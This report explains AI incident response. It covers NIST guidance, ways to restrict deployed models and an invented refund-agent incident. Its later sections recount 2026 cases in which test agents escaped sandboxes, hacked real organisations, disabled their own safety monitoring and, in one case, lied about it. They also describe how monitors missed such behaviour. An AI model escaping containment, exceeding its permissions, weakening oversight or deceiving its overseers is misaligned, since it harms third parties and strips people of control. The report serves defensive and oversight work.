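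This draft offers a rough measure of how different AI incidents are from other security incidents. For protecting AI systems, Megas and colleagues had nothing AI-specific to add on method for 8 of the 13 Respond outcomes, and wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The other five outcomes are:

- coordinating with third parties, such as an outside provider of AI services
- checking incident reports
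- sorting incidents into categories
- finding the root cause
- preserving incident data, including which version of a dataset the developer used to train a model

They gave root-cause analysis the top priority in all three areas and wrote that diagnosing attacks on AI may require new expertise, tools and methods. The AI RMF also offers the least help with finding causes, so root-cause analysis looks like the most useful single thing for NIST to add.

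Eight may be too many. Containment is one of the eight because, according to the draft, its methods stay the same even though incidents started by AI can move faster than people, which makes containing them more important. Yet under AI for cyber defence, the draft describes an AI-specific containment step: quickly withdrawing a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges. This step would make just as much sense for an agent that handles refunds.

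Some readers of the draft had similar doubts. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, reports that NIST received more than 1,400 comments. Some commenters called the phrase about standard practices ambiguous and warned that it might hide how AI changes the risk. NIST prefers to replace the phrase with a plainer statement that it identified no AI-specific considerations. It also prefers to drop the priority ratings, because priorities differ between sectors and may soon be out of date. Dropping them is reasonable for a document so widely read, though without ratings a small security team would find it harder to see that root-cause analysis should come first.

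The essay also has evidence on whether to add more frameworks. NIST writes that stakeholders have consistently felt strongly that the profile should build on what already exists rather than create something new for AI cybersecurity. These stakeholders were interested in a cybersecurity document, so their view is a poor guide to what is needed for failures without an attacker.

In August 2026 NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which covers the January workshop on the draft profile. According to the report, participants raised governance problems, the need for consistent AI terms and the question of how to keep the profile stable over time. NIST's page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), published the same month, still listed the profile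 as a draft.

NIST is also linking AI to the CSF through a draft guide for managing all of an organisation's technology risks together, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026). The guide covers AI alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain risks, and connects their management to the six CSF functions. A company that adopted this approach could put AI incidents under Respond even if the AI RMF never changed. Comments on the draft are open until 7 December 2026.

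Failures without an attacker first received serious attention at the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. One session covered attacks on AI, another covered misuse and malfunction, and a panel discussed who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. Raunak and Cihon asked participants whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents. Nelson asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance. It would be sensible to settle that question before anyone drafts a new function.

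The workshop also heard a case for keeping related activities separate. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the three activities in its title. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority. The AI RMF covers identifying incidents and sharing information in a single entry, Govern 4.3, so a company could mark it complete after joining an industry forum without having planned what to do in an emergency.

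NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November 2026. According to its announcement, the main areas for future work include updating its cybersecurity guidelines on incident response, among them the guide that Nelson and colleagues rewrote in 2025, and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Other work will cover monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing, and how responsibilities divide among developers, deployers and users. This work could fill much of the gap, since evidence and responsibilities are two of the AI RMF's weak points, but NIST does not list a fifth function for the AI RMF among these areas.

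The plan is most definite about AI incidents that resemble ordinary security incidents. In it, NIST discusses updating the cybersecurity guidelines but only exploring resources for developers, although it and two partner agencies had already issued key practices for AI training in October. Most of the incidents in Brennen's sample, however, involved no attacker. The recommendations that Raunak and Cihon proposed for misuse and malfunction would put national security and public safety first, so the scattered entries in the AI RMF are still NIST's main guidance for cases like that of the bank's rejected applicants.

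## How does an organisation respond when an AI system fails?

An organisation responds to an AI failure much as it would to a security breach. Staff notice the problem, judge how serious it is, limit the damage, look for the cause and restore the service. Robert Saul runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. In an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026), he called the traditional four-phase incident response cycle proven, but wrote that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. Responses to failures without an attacker need at least as much rethinking, because there may be no intruder to lock out and no single flaw to patch.

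### Preparation

Security teams list their computers and accounts so that they know what to isolate, but with AI the list has to cover more. In slides for the same workshop, Saul (2026) recommended four preparations: listing the accounts and keys the system uses to act, mapping the data that flows in and out, writing down how the system degrades and where problems could look like normal behaviour, and drawing one decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the company can isolate without breaking the rest of the business, and the consequences of doing nothing.

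Brennen, who works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends writing a *short-term containment plan* for every AI system before deployment. The plan sets out what to do with the system while staff look for the cause of a failure, which can take weeks. This may be the most useful idea in any of the guides, because writing the plan requires a company to work out how it would manage without the model before anyone depends on it.

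A developer's customers need a similar plan. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers and customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. It also recommends contracts that let the developer restrict the model. The paper warns that fallbacks are unsuitable in some areas. For a decision to launch nuclear weapons, for example, it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

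Someone must also have the authority to turn the system off. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives sample roles in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025): an engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. O'Brien and colleagues describe a way to spread this authority more widely, using the example of Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. A company that copied this would be less likely to act too late, but would probably have more needless stoppages.

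Organisations use drills to test how well they respond. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* has included two exercises. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the agency's playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

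### Detection and triage

It is easy to build a monitor that detects when a server has stopped answering, but much harder to build one that detects wrong answers, because they can be just as quick and polite as correct ones.

The best data on this come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Chen's team analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with incidents in its other cloud services.

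| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Share of monitors' reports that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in scaled units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI missed more incidents and raised more false alarms than those for other services, and staff took about 70% longer to bring an incident under control. This is partly because the generative AI services were young. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The gap may well have narrowed since early 2024.

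These incidents were service faults, and most did no harm that the OECD's definition covers. Among the severe ones that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about half involved slow or degraded performance and over a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter. The 38.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about how people discover AI harms. The share is probably higher for harms, since Chen and colleagues found that users often had to report the invalid outputs.

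A customer who tells a chatbot that it is wrong may not have told anyone at the company, so the company needs a way for people to report problems and someone to read the reports. Staff may also misread these reports. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), notes that an AI incident often looks like an ordinary cybersecurity incident until later analysis points to the AI.

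Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection is now the weak point for agents. Containing an agent requires seeing what it does. Companies quickly tightened their controls after agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, but the ability to notice a loss of control has not kept up with what agents can do.

Triage, the step of ranking incidents and assigning them to a team, changes less. CoSAI suggests ranking incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, legal exposure and the effect on customers or patients, which would suit most security teams. In the Microsoft data, staff had to reassign 9.3% of the incidents that monitors caught and 14.3% of those that people reported, partly because a monitor's ticket usually names the faulty service and a person's complaint may not. That difference is too small for misdirected reports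 to explain much of the delay.

### Five ways to restrict a model

Containment offers more choices with AI than with a stolen password. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out a range of measures that a developer could take after releasing a model, which they called *deployment corrections*. They had in mind the most capable models, offered through an interface that the developer controls, and sorted the measures into five groups:

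- *Limits on users:* the developer blocks particular people or groups, or restricts access to an approved list.
- *Limits on access frequency:* it caps the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications.
- *Limits on capabilities:* it filters dangerous outputs, reduces how much text the model can take into account at once, or stops customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes).
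- *Limits on uses:* it bans high-stakes applications, or stops the model from browsing the web and using other tools.
- *Shutdown:* it withdraws the model from the market, cuts power to the machines that run it, or deletes it.

A developer can combine these responses. In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes AI agents practical for the first time because they no longer have to stop several minutes into each hour. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and emergency services, spends several months identifying the culprits, and then lifts the limit again.

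Security teams already block accounts and slow down traffic. They have less experience removing one ability from a product while keeping the rest in service, and doing this is also less reliable with AI. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human feedback can steer it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability, so a determined user might still be able to access it.

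Shutdown is the surest measure and usually the most disruptive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that generated false information, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either model. Once other companies have built products on a model, shutting it down can break those products and, in some industries, could endanger lives. Customers may also move to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues worry that these risks will make developers hesitate to shut models down, and suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to reduce that hesitation.

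A company also risks shutting down too much. The AI Safety Institute judges a company's readiness by two abilities. *Observability* is how well staff can follow the system's data, internal state and reasons for its decisions while it runs. *Controllability* is how well they can limit the effects of its behaviour as the situation requires. Without controllability, staff can watch a failure but can't intervene. If they can intervene but lack observability, they can't find the cause, so they tend to stop more of the system than they need to. A company with neither ability is in the most dangerous position.

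Some failures happen too fast for people to stop. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest restricting a system automatically where a company can define a clear threshold, and leaving other cases to people. The threshold should be low for mild measures, such as filtering an output, and high for a shutdown. In another of their scenarios, the developer's system automatically suspends most access when customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. The team on duty later shuts down the whole model without waking the chief executive, as its playbook allows.

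### When the weights are public

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. All five deployment corrections depend on the developer controlling access. If the weights are made public or stolen, a user whom the developer has blocked can run a copy elsewhere, remove its filters and ignore a shutdown announcement. O'Brien and colleagues say their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models.

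An open model can also undermine restrictions on a closed one. In a third scenario from the same paper, people use a leaked model to devise prompts that get past the filters of a stronger, closed model. The stronger model's developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but the leaked model might help attackers break into their accounts, so the developer withdraws its own model completely.

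O'Brien and colleagues proposed two partial remedies. Developers could look for other ways to provide the benefits of open release, such as outside research on the model. Governments and developers could also work with cloud companies, because most large-scale use of AI, including open models, runs on their machines. A cloud company could check the identity of customers who rent many chips, help trace a harmful system to whoever deployed it, and cut off its computing power. Cloud companies could do little about a model small enough to run on someone's own computer.

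More recent guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), advises AI companies to find and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. This helps against theft and agents that copy themselves, but not after a developer has deliberately published the weights. The developer of an open model can still stop distributing it, warn users and publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

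### Investigation

In a typical software break-in, investigators hope to find the flaw the attacker used and patch it. But a strange output from an AI system can have several unrelated causes. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse. A worn-out graphics chip, for example, can make a working model produce gibberish.

Still, some AI failures have ordinary causes. Chen and colleagues traced the severe Microsoft incidents to infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customer mistakes (14.1%) and operating errors (12.7%). None of these categories is a fault in what a model learned. This partly reflects the kind of incident they studied, but it is a good reason to check settings and recent changes before blaming the model.

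A bigger difference from ordinary software is that a failure may not recur when an engineer repeats the input. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If a model makes a certain mistake one time in 20, an engineer who replays the conversation ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

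Besides the customer's complaint, investigators therefore need the exact input, the version and settings of the model, the documents it retrieved and a log of what it did with its tools. Brennen recommends that a response policy include procedures for reproducing and verifying an incident, and instructions on chain of custody, the record of who has handled each piece of evidence. The policy should also specify when to keep watching a failure and when to step in.

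### Recovery and follow-up

Engineers often restore a service without correcting the original fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe Microsoft incidents, but staff resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. A code change takes time to write, test and release. Engineers improvised in 22.4% of cases, for example by slowing down one heavy user, and restored an earlier version of code or settings in 15.2%. Another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. In Microsoft's other services, improvised fixes accounted for 54.7%.

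Restoring an earlier version is quick, but it also restores that version's faults. If a developer released a new model partly because users had learned to trick the old one, users can trick the old model again once it is restored. The earlier version may also have the fault that prompted the rollback. In the scenario with the 3% threshold, the developer discovers that its model hijacked other customers' requests to gain computing power, and refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

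CoSAI recommends checking performance, safety and legal compliance before a model returns to service. Checking for a rare fault takes a lot of testing. If a corrected model makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be about 1%. At 100,000 conversations a day, that would mean 1,000 mistakes a day.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to meet an extremely high standard before bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. They add that service contracts may promise a minimum amount of time online, which puts pressure on developers to hurry. They argue that developers should write exceptions into these contracts and warn customers whose safety depends on the model before warning other customers.

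CoSAI advises the company to hold a "blameless" review after the incident, looking for faults in the process rather than someone to punish, and to list the changes needed, with an owner and a deadline for each. It also recommends using records of the incident to train the model. The company should keep some of those records back for testing, because a model trained on all of them may do well on those examples and still fail on similar ones.

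### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their guidance after AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests that summer. The guidance's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit those that deploy such agents. The practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident guide.

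The guidance covers control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions it was not instructed to take and compromises limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, but a control incident originates in the AI system and can therefore happen outside computing. The agencies' examples include moving machinery without authorisation and making unauthorised payments.

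When NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance's definition could cover even an agent that switched off its own monitoring during an internal test. Companies should use the broader definition, since they would want to know about such an agent before it reached anyone else.

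The agencies group the practices into five stages:

- *Prepare:* (1) build technical controls; (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- *Detect:* (3) monitor for unexpected activity; (4) check that the monitors work and protect them from tampering.
- *Respond:* (5) collect, keep and analyse evidence; (6) limit undesired activity and shut it down.
- *Recover:* (7) verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
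- *Report:* (8) coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify the government; (10) share information publicly.

The advice on preparation differs most from ordinary security practice. The agencies say a company should give an agent access only to what its task requires, tell it clearly where the task ends, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. It should discard computing environments after one use where possible, and limit communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate in unintended ways. The agencies also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, which most companies assume of attackers but not of their own software.

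To prepare its people, the company should define severity scores for incidents and near misses, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report what its agents have done to them. Outside reporting matters because the victim of a control incident may notice it before the company does.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that companies were doing almost exactly that because of the amount of data. People can't read it all, so organisations can realistically choose only how much of it people check and which alerts people must see.

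The agencies also want companies to write shutdown policies for when to take a model or a test offline. CyberScoop reports that they want senior executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for restarting, where haste is the danger, but it could delay an emergency stop unless staff may act first and inform the executives afterwards.

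Under the CSF, recovery mostly means restoring a service, whereas the agencies' recovery practice aims to ensure that an agent cannot get out again. The agencies' approach suits a developer that can leave a test switched off for a week, but is less help to a hospital or shop that needs its system back the same day.

None of the other guides fills that gap completely. CoSAI gives the most practical guidance on who does what, and its list of AI incidents includes bias and declining accuracy, but its six sample playbooks all concern attacks, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions. The AI Safety Institute explains well why companies shut down too much, but it offers a conceptual framework and leaves detailed procedures for later publications. Brennen's containment plan is best suited to a failure without an attacker, because it works before anyone knows the cause. An ordinary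 company could reasonably start with that plan, divide roles as CoSAI suggests, and use the agencies' technical controls for any agent that can spend money.

### A day of wrong refunds

The following example is invented. An online shop has a customer-service agent that runs on another company's model. Each hour, the agent handles 400 conversations and pays about 100 refunds. It can also issue vouchers and change orders. The shop's short containment plan lets the duty manager withdraw any of the agent's tools or shut the agent down without asking anyone.

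At 08:00 on a Tuesday, the agent starts refunding purchases that are too old to qualify. Replies are fast and payments go through, so the monitors show nothing unusual, and customer ratings rise slightly.

At 09:40 a warehouse worker tells the finance team that many refunds have no returned parcel. The duty manager has someone check 50 of the morning's refunds, and 10 are wrong, by an average of $60. If that rate holds, the shop is losing $1,200 an hour. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be between about $700 and $2,000.

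At 10:15 the manager declares an incident and considers three options. Staff can take over conversations at a rate of 40 an hour, and the shop estimates that each customer who has to wait costs it $5 in lost goodwill and repeat calls.

| Option | What happens each hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent alone | 20 wrong refunds | $1,200 |
| Withdraw the refund tool | 60 customers wait | $300 |
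| Shut the agent down | 360 customers wait | $1,800 |

On these figures, a shutdown would cost more than the fault, but they cover only the fault the manager knows about. Suppose the agent might also be giving customers' addresses to strangers, which would cost the shop $50,000 an hour. A shutdown costs $1,500 an hour more than withdrawing the refund tool, so it would be worth it if the chance of such a leak were above 3%. The manager withdraws the refund tool at 10:20 and has two colleagues read recent conversations for anything else odd. They find no leak, and the manager judges the remaining risk well below 3%. An engineer saves the logs, the agent's instructions and the model's version number.

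At 11:30 one of the colleagues notices that the agent has so far issued 35 vouchers, worth $1,400 in total, to customers who asked for refunds. Nobody had thought of the voucher tool as a way to pay people. The manager withdraws it, along with every other tool that can change an order or an account. The agent can now only answer questions, and another 50 customers an hour have to wait.

At 13:00 the engineer replays one of the bad conversations three times, and each time the agent correctly refuses the refund. But overnight the developer had updated the model and the shop had rewritten its returns policy, so the engineer runs 20 bad conversations ten times each with every combination of old and new model and policy. The agent gets 38 of 200 runs wrong with the new model and new policy together, and at most four wrong with any other combination. The new policy allows more time to return gifts,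 and the new model often treats an ordinary purchase as a gift.

At 15:00 the team considers going back to an earlier version. The old model wrongly told customers with faulty goods to pay for return postage, and the old policy would deny gift buyers the extra time the shop has already advertised. The team instead rewrites one sentence of the new policy so that a purchase counts as a gift only if the buyer marked it as one at checkout. The agent then makes no mistakes in 300 test runs, so its error rate is probably below 1%, which would cost less than $60 an hour.

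At 17:00 the manager restores the tools for changing orders and accounts, and the refund tool for amounts up to $50, with staff checking one refund in ten. The voucher tool stays off until the next day. By then the shop has lost about $2,800 in wrong refunds, as well as the vouchers, and the restrictions have cost about $3,400 in delays. If the refund tool had stayed on until 17:00, the shop would have paid out about $8,000 more in wrong refunds. The shop lets customers keep the wrong refunds because recovering them would cost more than they are worth.

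The following week the shop makes three changes. Staff must test the agent before changing the returns policy, the developer agrees to give notice of updates, and the finance system raises an alert when refunds without a returned parcel exceed ten in an hour. On the day of the incident, that alert would have gone off at about 08:30.

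## How did AI companies handle the agent incidents of 2026?

When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the companies that built them usually took weeks or months to find out. Most of these agents were being trained or tested, with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The table gives the dates for the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | Date | Detection | Containment | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
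|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–12 July, with warning signs from May | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | The agency was securing the portal by 14 September | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
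| Anthropic's first three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | The test had ended months earlier | By 9 September | 9 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to take the test on isolated machines, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared service for installing software. This gave them access to the internet and a place to leave each other messages, and they went looking for answers to the test. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved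 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

OpenAI missed two chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face's servers. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the people leading the response did not understand that the agents had been working together through the message board. By 8 July, the agents had built a new board and found another way onto the internet, and three days later they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

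The security team fixed the parts of the problem it could see but did not establish the problem's full extent, although the company already had some of the information the team needed. Establishing that extent is the purpose of incident analysis in the CSF.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received its first alert three days later, about odd activity in its own systems. It connected this activity to the intrusion on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

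OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that in June an agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into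 the Medicare portal, which belonged to another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It sent its email of 10 September to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The public learned of the break-in on 24 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days between the break-in and its disclosure, and the government for the other 14.

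OpenAI delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that it also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

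It can make sense to finish a full investigation before publishing a report, but it makes little sense to wait that long to warn the victim. Services Australia's staff checked the portal in mid-September and confirmed that it had a vulnerability. OpenAI had therefore known about the vulnerability for about a month before the government agency responsible for the portal did, and any criminal who found it in that time could have used it.

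### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. An outside partner had built tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

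In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic did not contain any of these attacks while they were happening. The repository's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, and the research model stopped on its own, which may have been luck. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points partway through the incident, it usually continued the attack.

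Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, identified the three incidents on the second and contacted the affected organisations three days later. At first it reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting records for a planned inquiry by METR, Anthropic found test runs that its review had missed. They included a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

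Anthropic also changed its account of the first three incidents. In July it attributed them mainly to the faulty test set-up and wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but when Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued. Anthropic also reported more serious damage in September. In July it had reported that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

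Anthropic attributed the mistaken diagnosis to its wish to disclose quickly. Quick disclosure was still right, because the affected companies needed to know that someone had been in their systems and could start changing passwords long before anyone understood why the model had done it.

### Cases that came out in other ways

OpenAI did not volunteer every incident. Starting in mid-May, its agents hijacked a German-language wiki about coding and made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it in early September, and that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. It added that it was "past time" to define standards for when to disclose such incidents. Days later, Fortune (2026)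 reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. In one case they had left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

OpenAI has since published much more. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. As far as is known, no journalist had forced OpenAI to disclose these two cases, and a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have kept quiet about them.

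Meta and Google have had incidents too. Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed a case in which a model accessed a real organisation during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. CNN reported Meta's case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's case, which became public in September, involved three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

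### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and move staff to safety work. Then a research model gained limited internet access, which showed that the August repairs were incomplete. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This second pause shows that OpenAI was by then willing to stop work over an event much smaller than the one at Hugging Face.

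OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

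Cutting the connection is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if nobody notices that an agent is misbehaving. In Anthropic's visa case, the model turned to a real government website when the practice copy failed to load. Without a live connection, it would have got an error message. But developers then have to build realistic copies of anything they want a model to practise on.

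The 35 seconds cover only the last step of a response. Under procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the run if they can't. If those limits still apply, a dangerous run could continue for an hour before anyone gives the order to stop. An hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took about a day to get from one server to several server clusters. But neither the 35 seconds nor the hour includes the time before a monitor detects anything, which was weeks for the Medicare portal.

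OpenAI also reports clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who has to respond, and who may stop or restart a run. These rules address what went wrong between May and July, when one team had seen the warning signs and another was in charge of the response. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

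Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as well as its cybersecurity tests. It also acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

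Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, to check this before every evaluation, and to make sure each task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". A model that finds a working connection can still follow the instruction, but the false statement may lead it to doubt that anything around it is real.

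When Anthropic replayed its first three incidents, the new blocking monitor caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half with the reasoning hidden. This is a problem for any company that relies on reading its models' reasoning, as OpenAI partly does, since reasoning that misleads a model may also mislead the monitor.

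The models have improved, but they still need containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

### What the companies learned

Publishing incidents has already done some good. If OpenAI had kept the Hugging Face case private, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July, and three organisations might still not know that a Claude model had been in their systems. Anthropic also used the published details to build a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude deliberately trained to cheat did in 38% of runs. This result supports OpenAI's view that cheating in training contributed to the incident, and any developer could now copy the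 test.

Outsiders have also had some access. METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the Hugging Face case the same day as OpenAI's, and Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and records. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

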